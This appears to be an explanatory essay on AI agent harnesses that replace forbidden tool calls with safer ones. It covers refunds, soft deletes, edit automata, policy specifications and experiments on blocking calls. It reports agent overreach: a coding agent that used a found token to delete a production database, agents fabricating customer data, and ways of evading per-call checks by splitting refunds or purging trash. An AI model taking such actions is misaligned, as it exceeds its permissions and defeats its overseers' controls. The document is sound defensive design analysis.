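# Substituting safer actions for an AI agent's forbidden tool calls

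## What it means to replace a forbidden tool call

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by sending an email, changing a database record or paying a refund. The model itself produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The call `refund(4417, 1200)`, for instance, requests a refund of $1,200 to customer 4417. The program around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the function and returns the result. An organisation that deploys an agent can set rules on which calls may run. If the agent requests a forbidden call, the harness can refuse it or run a safer call in its place, which is called substitution.

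### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as language models that use tools in a loop and choose their next steps based on the results. Each pass begins when the harness sends the model a prompt with its instructions, the user's message and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call. The harness runs the call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. InfoQ (2026) describes this sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop ends when the model responds without calling a tool, and that response goes to the user. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, the model in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent receives the full history on every pass, including all earlier calls and results.

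The result of a tool call is the agent's evidence about the world. The model can check the shop's ledger only through another tool call. Anthropic calls such results "ground truth", which is accurate as long as the result describes the call that the model wrote.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a language for writing rules about agents, describes the agent's loop formally. Given a user's instruction u and a current state sᵢ, the model picks an action aᵢ = Δ(u, sᵢ). Running the action yields an observation ωᵢ, from which the agent forms its next state, sᵢ₊₁ = Π(ωᵢ). Substitution replaces aᵢ with another action, aᵢ′, before anything runs, so the observation comes from aᵢ′. Because Π uses only the observation, the next state contains no sign of the swap unless the observation does.

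A real agent's prompt includes more than the formula does, because it also contains the call as the model wrote it. If anything, this makes things worse, because a request for $1,200 directly above the word "success" looks like a record of a $1,200 refund.

### A shop closes an account

Suppose a shop's support agent is closing the account of customer 4417. The shop's rules forbid permanent deletion, unreviewed refunds over $500 per customer per day, exports of card numbers from the order database, and unreviewed scripts on the live database. During this job, the agent encounters all four restrictions.

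| Requested call | Executed call | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the account permanently | A soft delete, which marks the account as deleted and hides it but lets the shop restore it for 30 days | The permanent deletion |
| Refund $1,200 | Refund $500 | $700 of the refund |
| Export the order history with card numbers | The same export with the card numbers masked | The card numbers |
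| Run a clean-up script on the live database | A dry run, which reports what the script would change, or a run on a copy of the database | Every change to the live database |

An agent can attempt a forbidden call without being malicious or confused. The shop may well owe the customer $1,200, and a reviewer could approve the full amount that afternoon, but the rule bars the agent from making that decision itself.

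The substitutes differ in how much of the requested work they do. The smaller refund does part of it, and the dry run does none. The soft delete is the hardest to recognise as a substitute, because the account disappears from the shop's ordinary screens just as it would after a permanent deletion, and an agent that searches for it afterwards will find nothing.

### Where the check sits and what it can do

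The natural place for a rule check is after the model writes a tool call and before the harness runs it. The *Tool Call Policy* in the draft Agent Policy Specification puts the check there and lets it inspect the tool's name, the arguments and the model's message. Code that the harness runs at such a point is called a hook, and it can change a call as well as stop it.

A rule in the prompt would not force the agent to comply, though it would be simpler. Microsoft points out in its announcement of the Agent Control Specification, a policy standard, that prompt instructions sit in the same stream of text as user input and retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may control. The standard lets a policy intervene at eight points in an agent's run, including just before a tool call and just after it, when the output exists but has not yet reached the model.

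The choice between these two points matters for the masked export. The harness can rewrite the query so that the card numbers never leave the database, or it can run the original query and mask the output before it reaches the model. Both methods keep the numbers from the agent, but only the first complies with the shop's rule, which forbids the numbers to leave the database.

When the harness checks a call before it runs, it can respond in five broad ways. For the $1,200 refund, it can allow the call, which breaks the rule. It can block the call and return a message that names the $500 limit. It can hold the call and ask a person, who may approve the full amount. It can stop the agent, which also delays the rest of the account closure. Or it can substitute a $500 refund and let the agent carry on.

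Blocking a call with a message and substituting another call may both put $500 in the customer's account. If the message tells the agent about the limit, the agent can request $500 itself, and its history then shows the call that ran. AgentSpec includes a response of this kind, in which the model receives an observation that its planned action violates a rule and then plans a corrective action. This requires another pass through the loop and gives up some control, since the model may correct itself badly. It might try three $400 refunds, which together break the daily limit but would pass a check that looks at each call in isolation. Substitution avoids this uncertainty by fixing the executed call in advance, but the agent's history then shows a different call from the one that ran, and somebody has to account for the difference.

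### Three records of one refund

After a substitution, we need to track which call the harness executed, which call the agent believes was executed, and which call the user believes was executed. An agent's belief here means whatever its later messages and calls take for granted, and need not imply anything about its inner life. In the shop, the user is sometimes customer 4417, who is waiting for the money, and sometimes the employee who gave the agent the job and wants the export and the clean-up done.

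These records can differ even without substitution. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If it doesn't, a tool may have failed or the model may have misread a result. With substitution, the harness has both the requested call and the executed call at the moment of the swap, so a designer can have it report the difference without anyone having to discover it.

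Suppose the harness pays $500 instead of the $1,200 the agent requested, and returns only "refund successful". This is a silent substitution, because nothing in the result shows that the harness changed the call. The ledger shows $500, but the agent proceeds as though the shop had paid $1,200 and tells the customer so. It may also mark the balance as settled and close the ticket, after which nobody is looking for the missing $700.

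A disclosed substitution returns a result showing that the agent requested $1,200, the harness paid $500, and $700 awaits review. This corrects the agent's belief but not necessarily the customer's, because the agent may still write that the refund "has gone through", which is true of the $500 but leaves the customer expecting the full amount. The payment system may also email the customer a receipt for $500 while the agent's history still shows that the full refund succeeded. If the customer then complains, the agent's history will wrongly support the claim that the full amount was paid. A designer who promises disclosure therefore has to specify whether it will reach the agent, the user or both.

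Automated tests can miss all this. Anthropic sketches checks for a support agent handling a refund, which require a refund with the status "processed", a refund call for no more than $100 and a clear explanation of the resolution. With the shop's $500 limit in place of the $100, the silent substitution passes the status check, and it also passes the amount check if the test reads the executed call. The explanation may be clear even though it gives the wrong amount. To catch the fault, a test has to compare the amount in the ledger with the amount in the agent's message.

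### Substitution in published designs

The idea of replacing an action is older than language-model agents. In runtime enforcement, the study of programs that enforce rules on other programs, an "edit automaton" is a monitor that can suppress one action and insert another. Several recent designs for controlling agents include some version of this idea.

The most explicit definition is in Errico's (2026) *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, an open specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they run. A conforming system must support five decisions: ALLOW, DENY, STEP_UP, DEFER and MODIFY. STEP_UP pauses the action until a person approves it, and DEFER suspends it while the available context is too thin or contradictory to decide. MODIFY lets the action proceed with transformed parameters, and the policy may include a function f(a) → a′ that turns the requested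 action into the executed one. The smaller refund fits this definition because only the amount changes. The soft delete fits only if the shop's delete function has a parameter for it. If soft deletion is a separate function, the harness has to call a different tool, which goes beyond Errico's wording.

Errico also distinguishes an action's output, which returns to the agent, from its effect on outside systems, and gives soft deletion as an example of a reversible effect. A substitution replaces both, so the agent sees the output of a′ and can easily mistake it for evidence that a took effect.

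Still, AARM gives little guidance on when to use MODIFY. Actions it classes as forbidden, such as dropping a production database, receive DENY regardless of context, and no row in its table of action classes and decisions leads to MODIFY. Errico also requires a signed receipt for every action, with the decision and the reason for it, but the list of contents mentions only one set of parameters and does not require both the requested and the transformed ones. The suggested test of the receipts covers allowed, denied, deferred and stepped-up actions, but not modified ones. A conforming receipt for the shop's refund would show that a policy changed the call, but might not show that the agent had asked for $1,200.

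The draft Agent Policy Specification permits five decisions on a tool call: allow, deny, redact, transform and audit (let the call run but log it for review). Its *PolicyDecision* page defines the two that alter a call. "Redact" masks, removes or replaces specific content, and "transform" sets a field to a new value or adds text before or after the existing one. A transform that sets the refund amount to 500 would take a few lines of configuration. A blocked agent receives a denial error, and the page gives "deny" an optional field for a reason, which "redact" and "transform" lack. If a developer implements the format without additions, the agent can therefore notice a refusal but may not notice a substitution.

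AgentSpec has four responses to a broken rule: stop the agent, ask the user to inspect the action, have the model re-examine its plan, or invoke a predefined action. The last, called corrective invocation, amounts to substitution when the predefined action replaces the planned one. Wang and colleagues report strong results for their system, but these are limited evidence about substitution because several of their example rules use other responses. A $100 transfer to somebody called Bob requires the user's confirmation if Bob is not a verified family member. The sample rule for a coding agent also involves asking the user, and the rule for a household robot about to pour water on a laptop stops the robot. The driving tests do use corrective action. When a rule detects a vehicle within 10 metres, it resets the car's following and overtaking distances. With such rules, the simulated cars complied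 with the law in every run of the scenarios tested. This is good evidence that a controller can safely swap one driving setting for another, but a driving controller does not have to explain its actions to a customer afterwards.

Microsoft's standard moved towards substitution as it developed. The announcement lists four verdicts (allow, warn, deny and escalate) and treats redaction as an additional effect. The version in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, replaces those effects with a separate "transform" verdict. If the policy software itself fails, it returns "deny" and applies no transform, so the call is refused, never half-rewritten. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, by contrast, specifies a component that returns allow or deny decisions. A shop that relied on such decisions alone would have to refuse the $1,200 refund or pay it in full.

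## Deciding whether to substitute or refuse

A harness can refuse calls using only a rule that identifies the forbidden ones, but to substitute, it also needs another action to run. Designs such as AARM let whoever writes the policy choose that action. Since the early 2000s, researchers in runtime enforcement have studied monitors that rewrite a program's actions, and their results explain why a rule alone cannot determine which action to substitute. Recent experiments with language-model agents help answer the more practical question of whether refusing is good enough.

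### Monitors that halt and monitors that edit

Runtime enforcement treats a program's run as a sequence of actions, and a policy as a test that each sequence passes or fails. The monitor is an automaton, a machine that receives one action at a time, outputs zero or more actions, and updates its state to store whatever it needs later. The simplest kind, a truncation automaton, can only let actions through or terminate the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker) defines automata that can also suppress an action or insert new ones. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses an automaton that can do all of these things.

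Suppose an edit automaton enforces the shop's refund limit, and the agent writes three calls:

`lookup(4417); refund(4417, 1200); close_ticket(4417)`

The automaton's state is a number r, the amount the shop has refunded to this customer today, which starts at 0. The lookup moves no money, so the automaton outputs it unchanged. The refund would take r to 1,200, which is over the limit of 500. The automaton suppresses it, inserts `refund(4417, 500 − r)`, which comes to $500, and sets r to 500. It then outputs the last call unchanged. The executed sequence is:

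`lookup(4417); refund(4417, 500); close_ticket(4417)`

Because r carries over between calls, the automaton can also handle an agent that splits the refund into three payments of $400. It would pay $400, then $100, then nothing.

Given the same three calls, a truncation automaton would run the lookup and then terminate the agent. A suppression automaton would run the lookup, skip the refund, and close the ticket. An insertion automaton could add a note for a reviewer, but it cannot remove the $1,200 refund, so it would also have to terminate the agent.

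### What soundness and transparency leave open

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes two properties that researchers commonly require of an enforcing monitor. Let σ be the sequence of requested actions, A(σ) the sequence the monitor outputs, and P(σ) the statement that σ obeys the policy.

- **Soundness:** P(A(σ)) holds for every σ. Whatever the program requests, the executed sequence obeys the policy.
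- **Transparency:** if P(σ) holds, then A(σ) is the same as σ or equivalent to it. The monitor leaves good behaviour alone.

The refund automaton is both sound and transparent. So would be an automaton that replaced the $1,200 refund with a $1 refund, or with a $500 refund to customer 4418. When σ breaks the policy, soundness requires only that the output obey it, and transparency adds no requirement. Even the sensible version above closes the ticket while the shop still owes the customer $700, and neither property prevents this.

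Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found this gap in a standard example from the field, a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. Ligatti and colleagues had written an edit automaton for this policy by hand and also proved a theorem with a general method for constructing such automata. As an exercise, Bielova and Massacci tried to use the theorem to show that the handwritten automaton enforced the policy, but failed.

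The handwritten automaton and the one built from the recipe both let an honest purchase through. They differ when a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, then pays for two apples and takes two. The handwritten automaton outputs a warning followed by the purchase of two apples. The automaton built from the recipe outputs nothing, because it releases actions only when the whole sequence so far obeys the policy, and after the unpaid apple it never does. Bielova and Massacci had expected the output to include the browsing as well as the warning and the purchase. The English description they formalized was ambiguous in places, but they classed this case as a clear violation. In the shop, a monitor built from the recipe would withhold every later call in the job after one oversized refund.

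Cassar argues that whoever writes an edit automaton has to specify both what to enforce and how to enforce it. The shop's rule, "no more than $500 per customer per day", specifies only what to enforce. Cassar wants software to derive the monitor from the rule, and *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) does this for monitors that suppress actions. The paper's formal model also allows a monitor to replace an action α with another action β, but its method for automatically generating monitors produces only suppressions. This is understandable, since a rule that forbids α doesn't specify what β should be.

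A designer could also require the monitor to change the call as little as possible. This works for the refund, because $500 is the closest permitted amount to $1,200. But there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a permanent deletion and a soft delete, and a small change to a text can reverse its meaning, as deleting the word "not" from a contract can.

### The agent needs a result

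The basic model of edit automata also leaves out the results of actions, which matter a great deal for agents. In this model, a program's next action cannot depend on what the last one returned. *Using Edit Automata for Rewriting-Based Security Enforcement* (Ould-Slimane, Mejri and Adi) shows the problem with a policy that requires a program that increments a variable to send the variable's value immediately afterwards. The program sets y to 4, increments it, and sends y if it is greater than 4. When the increment arrives, the monitor cannot yet determine whether a send will follow, so it withholds the increment and lets the program continue as though it had happened. But y is still 4, so the program's test fails and the send never comes, even though the run would have obeyed the policy if the monitor had not intervened.

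Ould-Slimane and colleagues call this "feigning" an action, which for an agent is a silent substitution. They solve the problem by rewriting the program to test y + 1 instead of y. Nobody can rewrite a language model's next decision this way, but the harness can include the true state in the result it returns to the model.

A later model does include results. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, required every action to return a result to the program, though the result may be empty. Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, built this into mandatory results automata, which can transform both actions and their results, and Dolzhenko, Ligatti and Reddy (2015), in *Modeling runtime enforcement with mandatory results automata*, developed the model further. The shop's refund then involves four events:

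1. The agent sends `refund(4417, 1200)` to the monitor.
2. The monitor sends `refund(4417, 500)` to the payment system.
3. The payment system returns "success" to the monitor.
4. The monitor returns a result to the agent.

The monitor cannot skip the fourth event, because the agent's loop waits for a result. It can pass on the bare "success", invent a receipt for $1,200, or report both amounts. Because this model includes results in the sequence, it makes that choice explicit, and the policy can require the result of any changed call to describe the call that ran. A monitor that is sound for that policy cannot silently deceive the agent. The policy could also cover the customer, but only if the agent's messages to customers pass through the monitor.

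### What happens when a harness only blocks

Two experiments from 2026 tested a simpler approach, in which the harness blocks a forbidden call and the agent has to find another way. Neither tested substitution, so they can show only how much room blocking leaves for improvement.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs with written procedures. Each model attempted 50 airline jobs and 115 retail jobs three times in each of three designs, for 2,970 runs in total. In the plain design, the harness ran whatever the model requested. The other two added a planning step and a verifier, which was the same model with a different prompt. In one of them, the verifier's prompt also included the policy rules. When the verifier rejected a call, the model received the criticism and had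 up to three attempts in that turn. If none passed, the harness ran the last proposal anyway, which happened in only 28 runs. A run counted as a safe success if the final database was correct and an audit found no breach of procedure.

| Safe successes | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
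| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Others have cited Sah and colleagues' finding that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any row of the table. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), which is how *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes the result when it repeats the finding. A better summary is that these agents were very bad at following procedures, and that blocking their mistakes did little to help them.

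The 94% is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail jobs, and counts proposals, so one agent that keeps trying can add several interceptions. In that same setting, across all three designs, the audit found invented or ungrounded data in 93.7% of runs, so the verifier evidently let a lot through. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345 instead, and the simulated shop accepted it. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the whole finding as "Very Low" because it rests on one study of one benchmark.

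Substitution would probably not have done better than blocking for the most common violation, a call with a made-up customer number, because that call has no safer version. Sah and colleagues also describe a run in which blocking worked well. The agent tried to change a flight before checking the passenger's identity, and the verifier rejected the call. The agent then asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and finished the job. Only the passenger could provide that information, so no replacement tool call would have helped. Sah and colleagues suggest that future verifiers return a safe next step instead of a bare rejection, but they did not test this.

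Blocking looks much better in a second experiment. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied airline jobs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Its airline tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. Reddy and colleagues then added four "gates", short pieces of ordinary code that read the database before a change and either allow the call or reject it with a reason.

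Over 250 runs in each condition, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with its estimated chance of completing the same job all five times rising from 8% to 26%. The improvement came mostly from the 26 jobs in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. A newer model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test and call the result only suggestive.

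An agent can complete more tasks when the harness blocks some of its actions, because the benchmark grades the final database. If a customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation, the booking should stay unchanged. In one task of this kind, agents with gates succeeded in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them succeeded in at most one. This supports refusal specifically, because a substitute that wrote something else to the booking might have corrupted the record that the gate protected.

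The gates varied widely in quality. One, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, made 161 rejections in an audit, all of them correct, and accounted for most of the improvement. Another, which checked baggage charges, made 42 rejections, of which 40 were wrong. If this gate had substituted calls instead of blocking them, the harness would have altered 40 legitimate calls, violating transparency. A wrongly blocked agent at least receives an error that it can report. The gates had no clear benefit in the retail jobs, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls.

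The agent did not always finish the job after a correct rejection. In one case it kept running into the same gate and failed all five times. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the block and how much from the reason given with it, which matters when considering the alternative of refusing with advice.

The closest evidence on substitution comes from Dantas and colleagues' Agent-C, a system that intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call and steers it towards one that obeys the rules. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and a measure of task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues credit the second gain to the compliant alternative. But because Agent-C changes the call before the model finishes writing it, the agent's history contains the same call that was executed. The experiment therefore doesn't test the mismatch between requested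 and executed calls that makes substitution risky.

These results make a modest case for substitution. Blocking can protect the data very well, but weak agents often do nothing useful after a refusal. A good substitute would guarantee some progress. The case gets weaker as agents get better at recovering from refusals, and most of the evidence on recovery comes from small models.

### An argument for never changing a call

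Some designers rule out substitution. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that can permit an action, defer it for approval, or deny it. The checkpoint first puts each action into a standard form, so that two email calls with the same fields in a different order count as the same action. It then computes a fingerprint of that form. When it permits an action, it issues a signed pass tied to the fingerprint, and the tool will not run anything without a matching pass. A proposed $1,200 refund therefore either runs unchanged or does not run, and if the shop wants to pay $500, somebody has to propose a $500 refund.

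This has the advantage that the executed call cannot differ from the requested one. The agent's history correctly records what ran, and an auditor needs only one description of each action. Fatmi also criticizes current systems for responding to failures with retries, fallbacks and silent execution when they should refuse, and a careless substitution is one such fallback.

Fatmi's other main concern is determinism. The same action, under the same policy and in the same state, should always receive the same decision, so that an auditor can replay it later. Fatmi leaves the agent's intent out of scope for this reason. Determinism is a strong argument against any substitute that depends on guessing what the agent was trying to achieve, especially if another language model does the guessing. It is a much weaker argument against the refund cap, because min(requested amount, 500 − r) always gives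 the same result for the same inputs, and an auditor can replay it as easily as a denial. Fatmi's measurements cover things like speed, duplicate requests and attempts to bypass the checkpoint, so they don't settle whether customers are better off with a refusal.

Faramesh suggests a sensible default, which is to refuse a forbidden call unless substitution can be justified. Refusal requires less explanation and can go wrong in fewer ways.

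### A test for a proposed substitute

A substitute is acceptable if it meets five conditions:

1. It obeys the policy itself, including any limit that builds up over several calls.
2. It serves part of the purpose of the requested call.
3. The organisation can undo it.
4. The harness can describe it truthfully to the agent, and the agent to the user.
5. The steps that come after it are still valid, or the harness can hold the ones that are not.

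If the substitute fails any of these conditions, the harness should refuse the call or pass it to a person. Soundness guarantees only the first condition, so the designer has to check the rest separately for each pair of calls.

The $500 refund stays within the limit as long as the harness counts what the shop has already paid that day. It gives the customer part of the money, and "$500 paid, $700 awaiting review" accurately describes the result. The refund is hard to undo because the shop cannot easily take money back from a customer. This hardly matters if the order records confirm that the shop owes at least $500, since nobody will want to reverse the payment. If the claim is in dispute, the harness should hold the whole refund. The earlier trace fails the fifth condition because `close_ticket` is no longer a valid step. The harness has to hold that call until a reviewer has dealt with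 the $700.

Whether a soft delete can replace the account deletion depends largely on why the customer wants the account deleted. A soft delete takes the account out of use, which is enough for somebody who has stopped shopping there. The shop can reverse it for 30 days, and the agent can truthfully say that the account is hidden and recoverable. But if the customer has demanded that the shop erase their data, hiding the account doesn't meet the demand, and a later call that records the erasure as complete would create a false record. The agent should pass that request to a person.

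The masked export is an acceptable substitute if the harness masks the card numbers in the query, before they leave the database. An employee who wants to count orders by month loses nothing, but the file is useless to one who needs to match orders to card payments, who should instead get a refusal that explains why. Nobody can recall a file after sending it, so the export meets the third condition only in the weak sense that the file contains nothing the shop's rule protects.

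A dry run of the clean-up script changes nothing, so it obeys the rule and leaves nothing to undo. It is useful only if somebody reads the report and decides whether to run the actual script. It can also cause harm if later calls depend on the clean-up. Suppose the script removes duplicate orders, and the agent's next call sends an invoice for every remaining order. After a dry run the duplicates are still there, so some customers will receive two invoices. To prevent this, either the harness has to block the invoicing call or the agent has to understand from the result that the clean-up hasn't happened.

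Now suppose the shop must send customer 4417 a legal notice about a change to their contract, with a deadline for objecting. The notice is 3,000 characters long, and a rule requires review of any message over 1,000. The harness should refuse to send the notice and give the full text to a reviewer. Sending only the first 1,000 characters would obey the rule, but it could cut off the deadline, and a notice without its deadline may have no legal effect. The shop couldn't unsend it. Even if the harness told the agent exactly what it had cut, the customer would still receive something that looks like a complete notice. If the agent then counted the objection period from that day, every later step would depend on a notice that the shop never properly gave.

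## Soft deletes and smaller payments

A soft delete and a smaller refund each do only part of what the agent requested. Somebody still has to purge or restore the hidden record, and somebody has to pay or refuse the rest of the refund. Most failures of these two substitutes come from that unfinished work.

### How a soft delete works

In an ordinary database, a soft delete writes a timestamp into the customer's row and leaves the row where it is:

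`UPDATE customer SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 4417;`

Every normal query then has to skip rows with a timestamp, so that the customer doesn't appear on the shop's screens. Clearing the timestamp restores the customer. After a retention period, such as 30 days, a separate job permanently deletes the row.

Google's *Soft delete*, a standard for designing APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service), recommends that each soft-deleted record have a `delete_time` and a `purge_time`, and that a soft delete return the updated record instead of an empty reply. Those two dates give an agent evidence that the record still exists and of when it will be permanently deleted. An ordinary lookup doesn't provide this evidence because, under the related AIP guidelines, lists leave out soft-deleted records and a direct request for one fails with the error "410 Gone", unless the caller asks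 for deleted records.

Amazon's file store, S3, works in a similar way when its versioning feature is on, because it then keeps the earlier versions of each file. Suppose the shop stores customer 4417's invoice there as version v1, and the agent requests its permanent deletion. According to AWS's *DeleteObject*, a permanent deletion in such a store has to name the version. The harness can therefore turn the call into a soft delete by removing the version number:

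1. The agent requests `DELETE invoice-4417.pdf?versionId=v1`.
2. The harness sends `DELETE invoice-4417.pdf`.
3. S3 keeps v1 and adds a "delete marker", an empty placeholder that becomes the current version.
4. S3 returns 204, a code for success with no content. The headers give the marker's version number and the line `x-amz-delete-marker: true`.

An ordinary request for the invoice now returns a 404 error, as it would for a missing file, though AWS's *Working with delete markers* notes that the response also includes the header `x-amz-delete-marker: true`. Ordinary listings omit the file, and only a version listing shows v1 and the marker. To restore the invoice, somebody deletes the marker by its version number.

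If the harness passes on only the 204 status code, the agent can't tell that a substitution happened, because S3 returns the same code after a permanent deletion. The delete-marker header is also ambiguous by itself. AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains that S3 sends the same `true` when somebody removes a marker, which restores the file. The harness therefore needs both the response and the call it sent to describe what happened.

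Removing the version number can also do serious harm. If versioning was never turned on, the shortened call permanently deletes the file, which is what the original call was blocked to prevent. If v1 is an old draft that v2 has replaced, the shortened call leaves v1 in place and hides v2, which people are still using. Before removing the number, the harness should check that versioning is on and that the agent named the current version.

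The shop can add a safeguard by explicitly denying the agent a separate permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, in the S3 bucket's access policy. S3 then rejects attempts to permanently delete named versions or to delete unversioned files. AWS also advises denying permission to set lifecycle rules, since an agent could use one to make S3 remove the files automatically.

### Soft deletion in the service itself

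In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. Abdelwahab describes the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a `volumeDelete` call to Railway's API. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a support thread from the same month, a Railway employee had told another customer that deletions through the API had no grace period.

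Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the PocketOS data, apparently in full. Railway then changed the API so that all deletes are soft for 48 hours. This protects the data whichever route an agent takes. A hook that looked only for calls to a deletion tool would have missed the agent's web request. But the new API also changes what the call does for everyone, including scripts that rely on immediate deletion.

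The original call had also deleted the volume's backups, or at least made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway now delays that deletion as well. A soft delete protects little if it hides the main record but permanently removes the copies needed to restore it.

### What breaks while the record is hidden

A soft-deleted row keeps its unique values. nestarc's *Prisma Soft Delete* gives the example of a soft-deleted user whose email address can't be registered again. If customer 4417 returns after a week and asks for a new account, the agent will search for the old one, find nothing, and then get an error when it tries to create the new one with the same email address. A database designer can avoid this by applying the uniqueness rule only to rows without a deletion mark.

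Soft deletion doesn't free storage either. If an agent deletes old logs because a disk is nearly full, the disk stays nearly full, and the agent may delete more. In S3, delete markers also add a small storage charge.

Other code can still read the hidden rows. The essay *Soft deletion*, by an engineer who had worked at Heroku and Stripe, points out that every query needs a condition to skip deleted rows, and that people who query the database directly are especially likely to forget it. The essay also describes how soft deletes undermine foreign keys, the database rules that can stop somebody from deleting a customer who still has invoices. A soft delete never triggers such a rule because the row is still there. The shop's billing job might keep sending reminders to a customer whose account no employee can find.

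Software sometimes reports a failure even though the soft delete worked. Dashbit's *Soft deletes with Ecto and PostgreSQL* describes a setup where the database turns deletions into soft deletes. Ecto, the library between the application and the database, then reports that the deletion affected zero rows or that the record is stale. An agent could easily conclude that the deletion failed and look for another way to remove the data.

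Restoring a deleted row may not undo the deletion's other effects. According to *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, Roboflow, a platform for training computer-vision models, keeps deleted projects in a trash folder for 30 days but cancels their training jobs immediately. *Soft deletion* gives side effects like this as the main reason people rarely undelete anything. Heroku had soft deletion, but its staff had never tried to reverse one, so when an important customer deleted an app by accident, they built a new app and copied the settings and data across. The essay's author knew of no successful undeletion in more than ten years at three companies, though a former Stripe colleague later remembered a few.

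That is one engineer's experience, and people at those companies presumably meant most of their deletions. An agent's forbidden deletions are more likely to be mistakes, so the shop would need to restore data more often. It should practise a full restoration before treating soft deletes as reversible.

The essay recommends moving deleted rows to a separate table. Ordinary queries then cannot return them, foreign keys work again, and the purge takes one line of code. But restoring a row takes manual work, which is a serious drawback when the substitution is made because somebody may want the data back.

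### The purge

The shop's rule forbids the agent from permanently deleting an account. A soft delete with a 30-day timer still removes the account permanently after a month, and if nobody has decided to delete it by then, the substitution has only postponed the forbidden act.

A grace period helps only if the right person knows about it before it ends. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026), a Railway customer asks for help minutes after deleting the wrong volume. Railway automatically replies that a link sent to the account's email address can restore the volume within 48 hours. This works for someone who has just noticed their own mistake. But if an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the account's owner might not read the email until Monday, after the 48 hours have passed.

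The harness should therefore open a review task when the soft delete happens, include the purge date, and hold the purge until a reviewer approves it. The harness also has to block early purges. Roboflow, for example, lets users empty the trash immediately, so an agent with that permission could complete the forbidden deletion in two permitted steps.

Keeping everything forever would avoid accidental purges, but the shop would accumulate personal data it has no reason to hold. The purge job can also fail. The job in *Soft deletion* has to remove records from 30 tables in a single operation. If a developer adds another table and forgets to update the job, it may start failing a year later, when the first affected records are due to be purged.

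### When hiding data defeats the purpose

An agent might find a payment system's secret key in a shared file and try to delete the file permanently. A soft delete would leave the key readable to anyone who can open old versions, and even a permanent deletion wouldn't remove copies people had already made. The urgent step is to revoke the key, so the harness should alert someone who can revoke it instead of substituting a soft delete. A message that the file "has been deleted" could make matters worse by implying that the leak is over.

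Hiding a record isn't enough to meet a legal request for erasure either. *[DEE-505] Soft Delete vs Hard Delete*, a database design guide, states that teams must permanently delete or anonymise soft-deleted personal data to comply with Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The guide is weak authority on law, but Article 17 itself requires erasure "without undue delay". A soft delete could serve as the first stage of an erasure if the purge is certain to follow in time, but not if the purge waits indefinitely for a reviewer.

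The guide also notes that the law may require a business to keep financial records. Customer 4417's account might contain a profile that the shop must erase and invoices that it must keep, and a single deletion mark on the account handles neither correctly.

### Partial approval in card payments

Card networks have long had a way to approve less money than a merchant requests. Visa introduced its partial authorization service in 2005 for prepaid and debit cards without enough money for a purchase. In Visa's example, a customer wants to buy $95.50 worth of goods but has only $75.30 on the card:

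1. The merchant requests $95.50 and sets a field to show that its terminal can handle partial approval.
2. The card's issuer approves $75.30. Its response contains code 10, which means partial approval, along with both the approved amount and the original one.
3. The merchant subtracts one from the other and asks the customer for the remaining $20.20.
4. If the customer pays, the receipt lists both payments. If the customer gives up on the purchase, the merchant reverses the $75.30.

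Visa counted more than 140 million partial approvals in the United States in the year to October 2016, so substitution with disclosure can work on a large scale. The conditions are favourable, though, because the merchant has agreed in advance to receive smaller amounts, partial approvals have their own response code, and the merchant can keep the goods until somebody pays the rest. An agent that calls `refund` has made no such agreement, so the harness has to supply the missing information.

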